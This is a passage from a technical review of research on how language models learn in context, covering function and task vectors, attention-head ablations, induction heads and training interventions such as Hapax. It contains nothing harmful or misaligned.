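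*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) comes closer to isolating the task. It reports that restoring a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions, out of 4,096, recovered 78.8% of the accuracy lost through corrupted prompts, while restoring everything outside it recovered none. Inserting the component for a different relation shifted predictions towards that relation, but subspaces of the same size from other tasks had little effect. These results show that models can depend on a small part of the hidden state that identifies the task. They don't show that models use a map of relations learned from the prompt.

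*Context Is King* (2026) does report that such a map causally affected a model's predictions. When a prompt specified relations that conflicted with those stored in the model, the map that affected the predictions followed the prompt. The result may differ from the days-of-the-week experiment because a specification gives the structure directly, while a random walk gives only single steps. This may also be why explicit coordinates helped Lepori and colleagues' models.

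So a language model can use structure from its prompt, but that does not show that the original inference about random walks was correct. Copying explains most of what Llama does when it predicts the next step of a walk, and no intervention so far has damaged the map without also damaging the word information that copying needs.

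## Function vectors: intervening on the heads that carry the task

In a walk over a word grid, a model can usually find the next word by copying, because the same step has appeared earlier in the prompt. Copying doesn't work for most few-shot prompts. For example, after three pairs of opposites and the word "fast", the model should answer "slow", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Some part of the model has to pass on the information that the task is to find an opposite.

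Two groups isolated vectors that carry information about a task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built theirs from the outputs of a few attention heads. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used the whole hidden state of a single token. When both groups inserted their vectors into a model processing a prompt without examples, the model often performed the task.

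### Finding the heads

Consider the prompt "hot->cold, tall->short, empty->full, fast->". Todd and colleagues used ten pairs rather than three, and the probabilities below are invented, but the steps are theirs:

1. Run the model on many antonym prompts that it answers correctly, and record what every attention head outputs at the last token. Average each head's output over the prompts.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, which gives "hot->full, tall->cold, empty->short, fast->". The probability of "slow" falls from 0.60 to 0.05.
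3. Run the shuffled prompt again, but replace one head's output at the last token with its average from step 1. If the probability of "slow" rises to 0.12, the head's *causal indirect effect* on this prompt is 0.07.
4. Repeat this for every head, and average the effects over many prompts and tasks.
5. Add up the average antonym outputs of the heads with the largest effects. The sum is the *function vector* for antonyms.

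If $a(p)$ is a head's output on prompt $p$, $P_t$ the set of prompts for task $t$, $\tilde p$ a shuffled prompt, and $f(p)[y]$ the probability of the correct answer $y$, then

$$\bar a^{t}=\frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p\in P_t}a(p),\qquad \mathrm{CIE}(a\mid\tilde p)=f(\tilde p\mid a:=\bar a^{t})[y]-f(\tilde p)[y],\qquad v_t=\sum_{a\in\mathcal A}\bar a^{t},$$

where $\mathcal A$ is the set of selected heads. This is mediation analysis again, but the researcher sets the intermediate variable instead of estimating its effect from correlations.

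The researchers used 10 of the 448 attention heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. At the last token, the selected heads in GPT-J attend mainly to the answers in the examples.

Because step 1 averages over prompts with many different answers, a function vector mostly captures what the prompts have in common. It is therefore very unlikely to contain the answer "slow", whereas Xu and colleagues' subspace may have contained the answer "moon" itself.

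However, this method could miss a head that conveys only what kind of answer to give, such as a French word or a capital city. The shuffled prompt already shows this, so the head would restore little. Over six tasks, GPT-J was right 39% of the time with shuffled answers and 5.5% of the time with no examples.

### Adding the vector to a new prompt

To test the vector, the researchers added it to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way through the model (layer 9 in GPT-J). For the antonym vector and a prompt such as "wet->", the edit is $h_9 \leftarrow h_9 + v_t$, and the remaining layers run as usual.

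The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, on six tasks, using only queries that the model answers correctly after ten proper examples.

| | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1 | 5.5 |
| GPT-J + average hidden state | 79.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-J + function vector | 90.8 | 57.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3 | 8.2 |
| Llama 2 70B + function vector | 96.5 | 83.8 |

The second row uses the average of the whole hidden state instead of the selected heads. This average contains more information but works less well, especially without examples.

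The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. Given 'The word "x", means', with a real word in place of x, GPT-J answered with that word's antonym 1.5% of the time. With the antonym vector, it did so 55.2% of the time. With the English-French translation vector, it continued 'The word "daily" means' with "tous les jours".

Function vectors seem to do more than make certain output words more likely. The researchers multiplied each vector by the output matrix to see which words it promoted. The vector for plurals promoted plural nouns, but the one for antonyms promoted words such as "lesser" and "negate", which are rarely the answer. They then built new vectors that promoted the same top 100 words to the same degree. For antonyms, the new vector reached an accuracy of only 4.8%, compared with 48.2% for the original. Function vectors also lost most of their effect when the researchers added them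 in late layers, so the layers before those seem to use the antonym vector to find the opposite.

Some vectors can be combined by arithmetic. Taking the vector for "capital of the first country in the list", adding "copy the last item" and subtracting "copy the first item" gave a vector for "capital of the last country". GPT-J scored 60% with this vector, compared with 32% when given ten examples. The same method failed for translating the last word, scoring 6% compared with 45% for ten examples.

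### Task vectors

Hendel and colleagues call their version a *task vector*. (Other researchers use the same term for a difference between the weights of two models.) They ran the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "early->", and saved the hidden state at the last arrow after some layer $L$. Then they ran the model on "fast->" alone and replaced the arrow's hidden state after layer $L$ with the saved one. The dummy query ensures that the vector contains nothing about "fast". The replacement also erases any information about "fast" already stored at the arrow, so later layers have to get it from the position of "fast" itself.

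A task vector is a complete hidden state from one prompt that replaces a hidden state in another, whereas a function vector is a sum of selected head outputs, averaged over many prompts and added to the existing hidden state. Across 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, task vectors preserved about 80 to 90% of the models' accuracy with examples. Without examples or a vector, the models kept only 10 to 20% of that accuracy.

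### Sufficient, necessary and normally used

These experiments show that adding the vector is enough for a model to do the task without examples. The model still needs its other components, since the vector contains no list of antonyms. The experiments don't show whether the selected heads are also necessary when the prompt contains examples, because the examples might affect the answer through other routes too. They also don't show whether the model normally uses the vector as it does after an injection.

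*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested whether Gemma 2 2B could continue abstract patterns such as ABA, in which the third item repeats the first. Without examples, the model was right 1% of the time. Adding a function vector at layer 12 raised accuracy to 86%, compared with 0.5% for random vectors of the same length. With the vector still added, switching off nine heads that retrieve the answer reduced accuracy to 13%, so the vector works largely through those heads. However, the researchers multiplied the vector by 25 before adding it, so the result shows what the signal can do when amplified and is weaker evidence of what it does at its usual strength.

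Hendel and colleagues also tested a case closer to normal use, in which the examples stayed in the prompt. In one test, the examples gave the last item of a list as the answer, while the injected vector came from prompts whose examples gave the first. The later layers could still attend to the examples in the prompt, but the model gave the first item in 78% of cases. In two other pairs of tasks, it followed the vector in 77% and 95% of cases. So later layers rely mainly on the arrow's hidden state for the task, at least in these three pairs. Because the intervention replaced that entire hidden state, it does not show which part of the state matters.

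### Removing the heads

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested necessity by comparing function-vector heads with induction heads in twelve Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head two scores. The induction score measures how strongly the head behaves like an induction head on repeated random text, much as in Arditi's study. The function-vector score is the average causal effect described above.

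The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. The two scores are still related. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score. Removing many induction heads will therefore also remove some heads with a function-vector role.

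Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated their ablations with an exclusion rule: when they removed induction heads, they kept the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. They replaced each removed head's output with its average over the tasks rather than with zero, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Removing function-vector heads clearly lowered accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered it about as little as removing random heads. Without the exclusion rule, removing induction heads had lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, presumably because some induction heads also carried task information. In the smallest model, both kinds of heads mattered about equally.

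The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because the researchers chose them for their effect on correct answers in few-shot prompts but chose induction heads for an attention pattern in random text. They reduced this advantage by choosing heads on 26 tasks and testing on others, but the tasks were still similar. The exclusion rule also protects the induction heads with the largest effect on few-shot answers. The result therefore shows that copying alone contributes little to these tasks, not that heads with an induction pattern do.

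It also depends on what counts as in-context learning. As a second measure, Yin and Steinhardt used the difference between a model's loss on the 50th token of a text and its loss on the 500th, which shows how much a longer context helps with ordinary prediction. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. Arditi's ablations on word grids fit this pattern, since predicting the next step of a walk also depends on repetition in the text. (Many function-vector heads behave like induction heads early in training, so the two mechanisms may also be related in how they develop.)

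### One vector per example

The averaging that makes a function vector general also hides how a single prompt produces one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, therefore computed a separate function vector for each prompt, mostly in Gemma 2 2B. They then restricted attention so that the last token could draw only on the query and example $i$, and called the resulting vector $v_i$. With $n$ examples, they fitted

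$$v_{\mathrm{FV}}\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i v_i ,$$

using one set of weights $w_i$ for all prompts in a batch. The mean cosine similarity between the actual and the reconstructed vectors was at least 0.925 in every setting, and the mean $R^2$, the share of variation that the sum explains, was at least 0.875. When the researchers injected the reconstructed vectors into prompts without examples, they recovered most of the effect of the originals.

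Part of this follows from how attention works. Suppose a head gives a share $A_i$ of its attention to example $i$ and $A_q$ to the query, and that it gets the average content $m_i$ and $m_q$ from them. Its output is $\sum_i A_i m_i + A_q m_q$. If it could attend only to example $i$ and the query, and nothing else changed, its output would be

$$\frac{A_i m_i + A_q m_q}{A_i + A_q}.$$

When $A_q$ is small, this is roughly $m_i$, so the full output is close to the sum of the single-example outputs weighted by their attention shares. The less obvious finding is that fixed weights work for many prompts and for the sum of many heads.

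The weights can differ between examples. In a prompt about past tenses, "put->put" is ambiguous because it also fits the task of copying a word, whereas "go->went" is not. Wang and colleagues built prompts with about two ambiguous examples for each unambiguous one. In prompts with ten past-tense examples, three were unambiguous, so an even split would have given them 30% of the heads' attention. They received 32% when the researchers blocked attention between examples, and 61% in the intact model. The heads therefore focus on the informative examples much more when information can pass between examples first. On ordinary tasks, where all examples are informative, this exchange mainly weakened the heads' preference for the most recent examples.

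Exchanging information could improve the function vector by changing where the heads attend or by changing what they carry over. As Elhage and colleagues pointed out, attention heads compute these two things separately, and this makes it possible to swap them separately. Wang and colleagues took the queries and keys, which determine the attention, either from the intact model or from the run with blocked attention between examples, and did the same for the values, which determine the content. This gives four combinations. Let $F(1,0)$ be the accuracy after injecting a vector made with intact attention and blocked content, and so on. The contribution of attention is its average effect over the two kinds of content:

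$$\phi_{QK}=\tfrac12\big[F(1,0)-F(0,0)\big]+\tfrac12\big[F(1,1)-F(0,1)\big].$$

The contribution of content, $\phi_V$, is defined the same way with the roles reversed. For example, if accuracy were 0.40 for $F(0,0)$, 0.60 for $F(1,0)$, 0.45 for $F(0,1)$ and 0.70 for $F(1,1)$, attention would contribute 0.225 and content 0.075, which add up to the total gain of 0.30. In the actual experiments, attention usually contributed more, and more consistently, while changes in content sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

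In most of the ambiguous tasks, which examples received attention depended on the other examples rather than on the query in the prompt. Computing the last token's attention query vector with examples from an unrelated task shifted attention towards ambiguous examples. Replacing the prompt's query mostly reduced the total attention to the examples. In the capitalisation task, however, the prompt's query mattered more.

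### Heads that push against the right answer

Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found that some task-sensitive heads make the correct answer less likely. Wang gave three Pythia models prompts with four examples, each a pair of numbers from 0 to 7 labeled A or B. In the *hierarchical* tasks, the hidden rule was one of four, such as "the sum is greater than 7". In the *modular* tasks, it was whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

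Wang first selected the heads whose direct contribution to the output depended on the labels in the examples, and those with the largest contributions overall. Using pairs of prompts with the same query but different rules, Wang then measured whether each head pushed the answer towards the right label (*writers*) or away from it (*cancellers*). Finally, Wang set the outputs of each group to zero on 500 new prompts. The first three columns of numbers give the change in the log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one, in nats. The last two give accuracy in per cent.

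| Task and model | Without writers | Without cancellers | Without both | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy without cancellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6 | 61.4 |
| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6 | 60.0 |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8 | 65.4 |
| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6 | 59.0 |
| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6 | 58.2 |
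| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2 | 59.8 |

Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six settings. In the first row, the two groups have substantial effects that almost exactly offset each other. A researcher who removed all 14 heads at once would have seen no average change and might have concluded that the model does not use them.

A null result after removing a group of heads therefore means only that their effects sum to zero on the chosen measure. The direction of the effect can also depend on the measure. In the smallest model on the modular tasks, removing both groups lowered the average log-probability difference by 0.14 but raised accuracy by 8.4 points. The method of removal matters as well. When Wang replaced the heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros, the combined effect in the first row was −0.17 rather than 0. In Yin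 and Steinhardt's study, the effect of induction heads may likewise have been small because some heads helped and others hurt. Removing heads separately, or at least in groups with the same direction of effect, would show whether this happened.

The gains in accuracy are harder to interpret, because the models could barely do these tasks. If all rules and number pairs were equally common, a model that always gave the more frequent label would score 61% on the hierarchical tasks and 71% on the modular ones, matching or beating the intact models. Removing heads could therefore raise accuracy just by shifting the model towards that label. Such shifts may well have occurred, since the 1B model without its writers scored 31% on the modular tasks, close to the 29% it would get by always giving the rarer label. Replacing a head's output with an average should preserve most of its constant preference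 for one label. Even then, removing cancellers improved accuracy in five of the six settings, by 1.8 to 7.4 points, which suggests that the suppression is at least partly real.

Cancellers, which oppose the right answer in one task, can support it in another. When Wang removed the cancellers of the hierarchical tasks from the 410M model and tested it on antonyms, the score of the correct answer fell by 1.56 nats. It is unclear how many cancellers a standard function vector would include, because Todd and colleagues select heads with large positive effects, while Wang deliberately included heads with negative effects as well.

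### The same task in another format

Todd and colleagues tried their vectors on 20 other prompt templates. In prompts without examples, adding a vector raised average accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%. But all of these templates asked the model to write out the answer. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for seven relations, including antonyms, from two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models. They used English prompts, prompts in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions.

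Vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, and they grouped by format rather than by relation. So most of a function vector may encode the format, and only a small part the task. If vectors for different tasks can reach 0.90, the injection test is better evidence for Wang and colleagues' reconstructions than their cosine of 0.925, although that study used other models and normally chose the heads for each task separately.

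Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads that represent a relation in the same way in every format. They used RSA with a hypothesis matrix that marks pairs of prompts about the same relation, then summed the outputs of the best-matching heads into *concept vectors*. In all four models, the five best-matching heads did not overlap with the top five function-vector heads.

They then compared function vectors with concept vectors on prompts that mixed antonyms with translations into French. For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B originally favoured the French translation. An antonym function vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French prompts instead raised the probability of the beginnings of French words for "sweet". One from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket, the first character of an answer such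 as "(a)", by 53 points. Concept vectors from all three formats raised the probability of "sweet", by 49, 54 and 35 points.

But concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples, so they can strengthen a task that the prompt already suggests but can't introduce one. Using outputs from one format to restore single heads in another still identified the function-vector heads. A researcher who relied on RSA alone would have chosen heads that represent the relation more consistently but do little to make the model perform the task.

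### What a single vector can express

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that an injected task vector acts like a single example. They analysed simplified transformers whose attention has no softmax, trained to apply an unknown matrix to vectors. In such a model, the arrow token gathers a weighted combination of the examples, with an input part $\bar x=\sum_i\beta_i x_i$ and an output part $\bar y=\sum_i\beta_i y_i$. After an injection, the model has only this one combined example to learn from. Up to scaling, a single attention layer then predicts

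$$\hat y = \bar y\,(\bar x^{\top}x)$$

for a new input $x$. The matrix $\bar y\bar x^{\top}$ has rank one, so every prediction is a multiple of the same vector $\bar y$.

This rules out most tasks that work in both directions. Suppose a prompt contains both "a->A" and "B->b", so the model has to switch the case of any letter. A matrix $W$ would need to satisfy $y=Wx$ and $x=Wy$. If $W$ has rank one, both $x$ and $y$ are multiples of $\bar y$, which gives $y=cx$ for some number $c$. Then $x=Wy=cWx=c^2x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1, which leaves only copying ($y=x$) and negation ($y=-x$).

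Llama 7B roughly followed this prediction. With ten examples, it switched the case of letters perfectly. With a task vector, it scored 91% when every letter went from lower to upper case, 99% in the opposite direction, and only 55% on the mixed task, where it found the right letter but often the wrong case. As expected, task vectors did better on the exceptions, with 98% on copying and 73% on antonyms, which Dong and colleagues treat as a kind of negation. Some mixed tasks were hard even with examples. On the English and French one, accuracy was 54% with examples and 35% with a task vector.

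However, the theorem cannot apply literally to a real language model. If every prediction were a multiple of one vector, a task vector could not make the model turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B", since these answers lie in different directions. The later layers of Llama evidently do much more with the vector than the simplified model does. The failure on mixed tasks may also have a simpler cause. A task vector made with a dummy query such as "d" may already contain the instruction to write a capital letter, which would be wrong for about half of the test queries.

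### Task operators

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, replace the fixed vector with an operation that depends on the input. (This is a different group from the one that made labels from a model's own hidden states.) They start from an exact identity. Let $u$ be what a head collects at some token when the prompt contains examples, before its final matrix, and let $u'$ be what it would collect if it ignored the examples and divided all its attention among the other tokens. Then

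$$u = w\,u' + b ,$$

where $w$ is the share of attention that goes to tokens outside the examples and $b$ is the content that comes from the examples. If a head gives 70% of its attention to the examples, $w$ is 0.3. The examples thus do two things to a head: they add something, and they weaken what the head gets from the rest of the prompt. A function vector reproduces only the addition.

The values of $w$ and $b$ differ from prompt to prompt. The researchers averaged them over 32 prompts with the same eight examples, for every head in every layer, and applied the averages to new prompts without examples. They did this for the query and answer tokens as well as the fixed template around them. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Qwen3-8B. "Reverse" and "Deduplicate" are tasks whose answers depend on the whole input sequence, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

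| | Translation | Reverse | Deduplicate | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 58.8 |
| Task vector | 49.2 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 73.7 |
| Function vector | 36.7 | 21.1 | 57.0 | 63.6 |
| Task operator | 67.2 | 60.2 | 65.6 | 78.6 |
| Eight examples | 68.8 | 67.2 | 76.6 | 90.8 |

To test whether scaling and addition are both necessary, the researchers refitted each one and applied it alone at the template tokens of Qwen3-4B. Accuracy on translation was 67.2% with both and 0% with either one alone. Purely additive vectors can still work, however. On the task of writing words in capitals, the refitted addition alone also scored 0%, but an ordinary function vector, which is purely additive, reached 94.5% in the same model. Adding an average at every layer without the matching scaling probably distorts the hidden states more than adding one vector at one layer.

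The operator is more accurate but harder to interpret. It reproduces the average influence of the examples on every head, so its success provides little evidence about which heads carry the task. Applying it to only some of the tokens is more informative. In Qwen3-4B, translation hardly suffered when Xiong and colleagues applied the operator only to the template. Accuracy on Reverse fell from 39.1% to 8.6% when they did not apply it to the words of the query, and accuracy on Deduplicate fell from 17.2% to 2.3% when they did not apply it to the answer tokens. For such tasks, the examples change how the model processes the input and writes the answer, and a vector taken from the last token of the prompt does not capture much of this.

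## Changing the training to test a mechanism

Removing attention heads from a saved checkpoint of a model (ablation) can show whether the model needs them at that point in training, but not how it acquired an ability. Suppose copying heads form early in training and later give rise to the heads that carry task information. Removing the copying heads at the end of training might then have no effect, even though the model could not have learned to use examples without them. A finished model may also depend on a head that it could have done without, because something else would have developed in its place. Barez and colleagues make this point about induction heads. To find out whether an ability needs a head in order to develop, researchers have to change the training.

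### The phase change

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They followed 34 models through training, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. To measure in-context learning, they compared a model's loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, the gap grew abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss had a visible bump. They call this the *phase change*.

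Changes in individual predictions were consistent with copying. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, a model became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

The agreement between so many models is weaker evidence than it seems, because all models trained on a given data set saw the same texts in the same order. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, also found that batch size and context length predict when induction heads form, regardless of model size. Models with similar training settings should therefore go through the change at about the same time. Anything else that develops at that point would also coincide with the change, including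 mechanisms that combine heads from different layers, which Olsson and colleagues consider the most plausible alternative.

They therefore also changed the architecture. An induction head normally depends on an earlier layer for information about which token came before each position. In the "smeared key" models, each head could get it directly, by mixing the key vector $k_j$ that it uses to find position $j$ with the one before it:

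$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}.$$

The model learns the number $\alpha$ during training, and $\sigma$ turns it into a share between 0 and 1. With smeared keys, one-layer models developed in-context learning, which they otherwise never do, and two-layer models developed it earlier. Making induction easier therefore changed whether and when in-context learning appeared, which observation alone could not have shown. However, smeared keys help any mechanism that uses the preceding token, and the experiment measured only the loss gap.

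The evidence was strongest for small attention-only models. Removing induction heads from these eliminated almost all in-context learning by this measure, and Olsson and colleagues could explain from the weights how the heads worked. In small models with feed-forward blocks, ablation showed that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only suggested that they account for most of it. For the large models, the researchers had no ablations and at most 15 checkpoints per model, so the evidence was mainly correlational. But they found heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that copied random sequences and also helped with translation or matched abstract patterns, which makes a wider role plausible.

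### Heads that change their role

Yin and Steinhardt's ablations showed that few-shot accuracy in larger models depends mainly on function-vector heads. They also examined eight checkpoints from the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads initially had induction scores as high as those of specialised induction heads, but these scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. No heads changed from function-vector heads to induction heads.

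Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may help function-vector heads learn a more effective mechanism, which then replaces it. This doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Alternatively, the heads may combine induction with other mechanisms, which would make their attention more varied and lower their induction scores. If so, function-vector heads that do little induction should matter less, but removing them also did substantial damage.

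The one-way pattern may partly be due to timing. Since there were hardly any function-vector heads in the first 16,000 steps, few heads could have started in that role and moved to induction. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, which fits the stepping-stone idea but could also be a coincidence of timing. Yin and Steinhardt propose testing the idea by removing induction heads during training.

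A change to training can help show whether one mechanism depends on another only if it affects one more than the other. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model to which researchers added layers during training. The early additions disrupted both induction and function-vector scores, but both recovered. The model's few-shot performance started below that of an ordinary model and ended above it. Because both scores were disrupted together, the experiment can't show whether either kind of head depends on the other.

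### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tried several ways to keep a model from learning induction. They first penalised the attention pattern of induction heads, but the model learned to copy from positions one token away. They then reset the weights of any head whose induction score exceeded 0.3, and the model developed about three times as many such heads as usual. When they also reset the optimiser's record of those heads, training got stuck.

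Changing what the model gains from copying proved more effective. Aoyama and colleagues had found that the formation of induction heads depends on how often word pairs repeat in the data and how reliably the first word predicts the second. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) sped up, delayed or prevented the formation of the induction circuit in a very small language model by weighting parts of its training data differently.

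Şahin and colleagues call their method Hapax, after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. The model reads ordinary text, but the loss ignores every token that completes a pair already seen in the same context window. If $x_j$ is the token at position $j$, the ignored positions are

$$\mathcal M=\{\,j : (x_{i-1},x_i)=(x_{j-1},x_j)\ \text{for some}\ i<j\,\}.$$

If each word is one token, the loss for "Mrs Dursley smiled and Mrs Dursley left" excludes the second "Dursley" but includes the second "Mrs", because the pair "and Mrs" is new.

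The researchers trained two models with 1 billion parameters on 41.7 billion tokens, one in the ordinary way and one with Hapax, in which the loss ignored 31.7% of the tokens. To test copying, they gave each model 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, and checked whether it predicted the 25th. At step 5,000, the Hapax model's accuracy was 13.3%, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model. A third model, for which the loss ignored the same number of tokens at random, reached 93.5% at that step, so the smaller amount of training signal does not explain the difference. At the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's.

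The phase change also disappeared. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached an induction score above 80%, most of them suddenly. In the Hapax model, only one did, and it developed gradually over 1,800 steps.

### Few-shot tasks without copying

The researchers then gave both models 34 tasks that call for a new answer, such as naming a country's capital, with five examples each. Some tasks have few possible labels, so the right one can still appear in the examples. The researchers therefore ran a second version in which it never did. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

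| | Ordinary | Hapax | Ordinary, label excluded | Hapax, label excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 tasks | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |
| Past tense | 55.3 | 78.2 | 55.3 | 78.2 |
| Capital of a country | 29.6 | 42.3 | 30.7 | 42.3 |
| Word in capitals | 78.2 | 59.0 | 78.2 | 59.0 |
| Spanish to English | 7.0 | 11.7 | 7.0 | 11.7 |
| Antonym | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Sentiment | 64.6 | 17.4 | 2.7 | 36.8 |
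| News topic | 32.7 | 5.6 | 0.3 | 7.4 |

With ordinary examples, the two models differed by a statistically significant amount on 22 tasks, and the Hapax model was better on 13 of them. With the right label excluded, it was better on 26 of 28. In this second version, accuracy began to rise at about the same time in both models, so the missing phase change didn't delay it.

The count of 26 out of 28 probably exaggerates the Hapax model's ability, because its training discourages copying. At every position that counts towards the loss, the right token has never followed the current one earlier in that context, so the model can lower its loss by avoiding any token that has. If a sentiment task has only two labels and the examples exclude the right one, all five examples show the wrong label, and a model that avoids repetition will tend to choose correctly without judging the sentiment. For example,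 in a larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters, the Hapax model's accuracy on sentiment rose from 28.8% to 86.7% when the researchers removed the right label from the examples.

With ordinary examples, the same tendency to avoid repetition hurts the Hapax model, because the right label has usually appeared already. This may explain much of its loss on sentiment and news topics. The fairest comparison is on tasks whose answers rarely repeat, such as word forms and translation. Excluding the right label barely changed the scores on these 12 tasks, and the Hapax model was better in all eight significant comparisons. Part of this advantage may come from not repeating an earlier answer by mistake. The ordinary model was clearly better at writing a word in capitals, where answers also rarely repeat.

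Both models were poor at many of the tasks. On average, they translated about 4 to 6% of words correctly, and they found almost no antonyms. The experiment shows that a model can begin to learn such tasks with much less copying, but it provides little evidence about tasks that neither model could do. The main results come from one training run per method, though two more pairs of runs and the 2.8-billion-parameter pair showed similar patterns. In the larger pair, Hapax averaged 25.2% with ordinary examples and the ordinary model averaged 23.0%.

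A stricter version of Hapax also ignored tokens that completed a merely similar pair, such as one differing only in a space before "National". It ignored 52.5% of all tokens and lowered accuracy on random repetition by 89%. With ordinary examples, this model did worse on 17 of the 24 tasks that showed a significant difference, and averaged 10.9%. With the right label excluded, it did better on 16 of 26, but its average was lower than the ordinary model's (12.8% against 15.1%). Şahin and colleagues did not train a control that ignored as many tokens at random, so the weaker results could come from losing other useful training signal. Oddly, the stricter version was the best of the three at antonyms, with 7.3%.

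### What remained of induction

Function-vector heads still developed in the Hapax model, and removing them hurt these tasks more than removing the heads with the highest induction scores. This is evidence against a strong version of the stepping-stone idea, in which function-vector heads can form only after many induction heads suddenly appear.

A weaker version of the claim is still possible, because Hapax did not remove induction completely. Some of the remaining induction may come from the random starting weights. When the researchers inserted the output of an early layer from step 5,000 of ordinary training into an untrained model, the highest induction score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads whose scores increased included two of the three strongest matching heads in the trained Hapax model.

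Hapax may also encourage part of the mechanism. To avoid a repetition, a model has to find what followed the current token earlier, the same search an induction head performs. Of the ten heads in the Hapax model that did this search best, six lowered the probability of the token they found, compared with two in the ordinary model. The experiment is therefore better evidence that few-shot learning can develop without strong copying than that it can develop without this search.

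The experiment also doesn't show how function-vector heads form in ordinary training. They may normally develop from induction heads but still be able to form another way when copying doesn't help the model predict the next token.

### Why the token-loss difference mostly tracks copying

Yin and Steinhardt call the measure used by Olsson and colleagues the *token-loss difference*, to distinguish it from few-shot accuracy. Later tokens are more likely to repeat something, so learning to copy lowers a model's loss more at position 500 than at position 50. Suppose copying can predict 5% of tokens at position 50 and 25% at position 500, and lowers the loss on each of them by 2 nats. The average loss falls by 0.1 nats at position 50 and by 0.5 at position 500. The token-loss difference rises by 0.4, about the level Olsson and colleagues observed after the phase change, even if the model can't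 do any few-shot task.

During training, the Hapax model's token-loss difference got worse while its few-shot accuracy on new-answer tasks improved. When Şahin and colleagues calculated this measure using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token, the ordinary model's sudden jump disappeared and the two models' scores no longer differed significantly.

This explanation fits an odd earlier finding by Olsson and colleagues that, after the phase change, the token-loss difference was nearly the same in a two-layer model and in one with 13 billion parameters. The difference also hardly changed with further training, whereas few-shot accuracy in the Pythia models kept rising throughout training.

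The measure still captures in-context learning in the broad sense, since copying a name from earlier in a text lowers the loss. Olsson and colleagues' evidence therefore still holds for that kind of learning, especially in small models. It doesn't apply to tasks where the model has to produce something new.

### Adding copies to the training data

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, took the opposite approach and gave models more practice at copying. Their method, Bi-Induct, inserts snippets between the natural texts. Each snippet consists of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. One version repeats the tokens in their original order, another reverses them, and a third mixes the two. At the start of training, a snippet preceded half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and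 1 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation with and without snippets.

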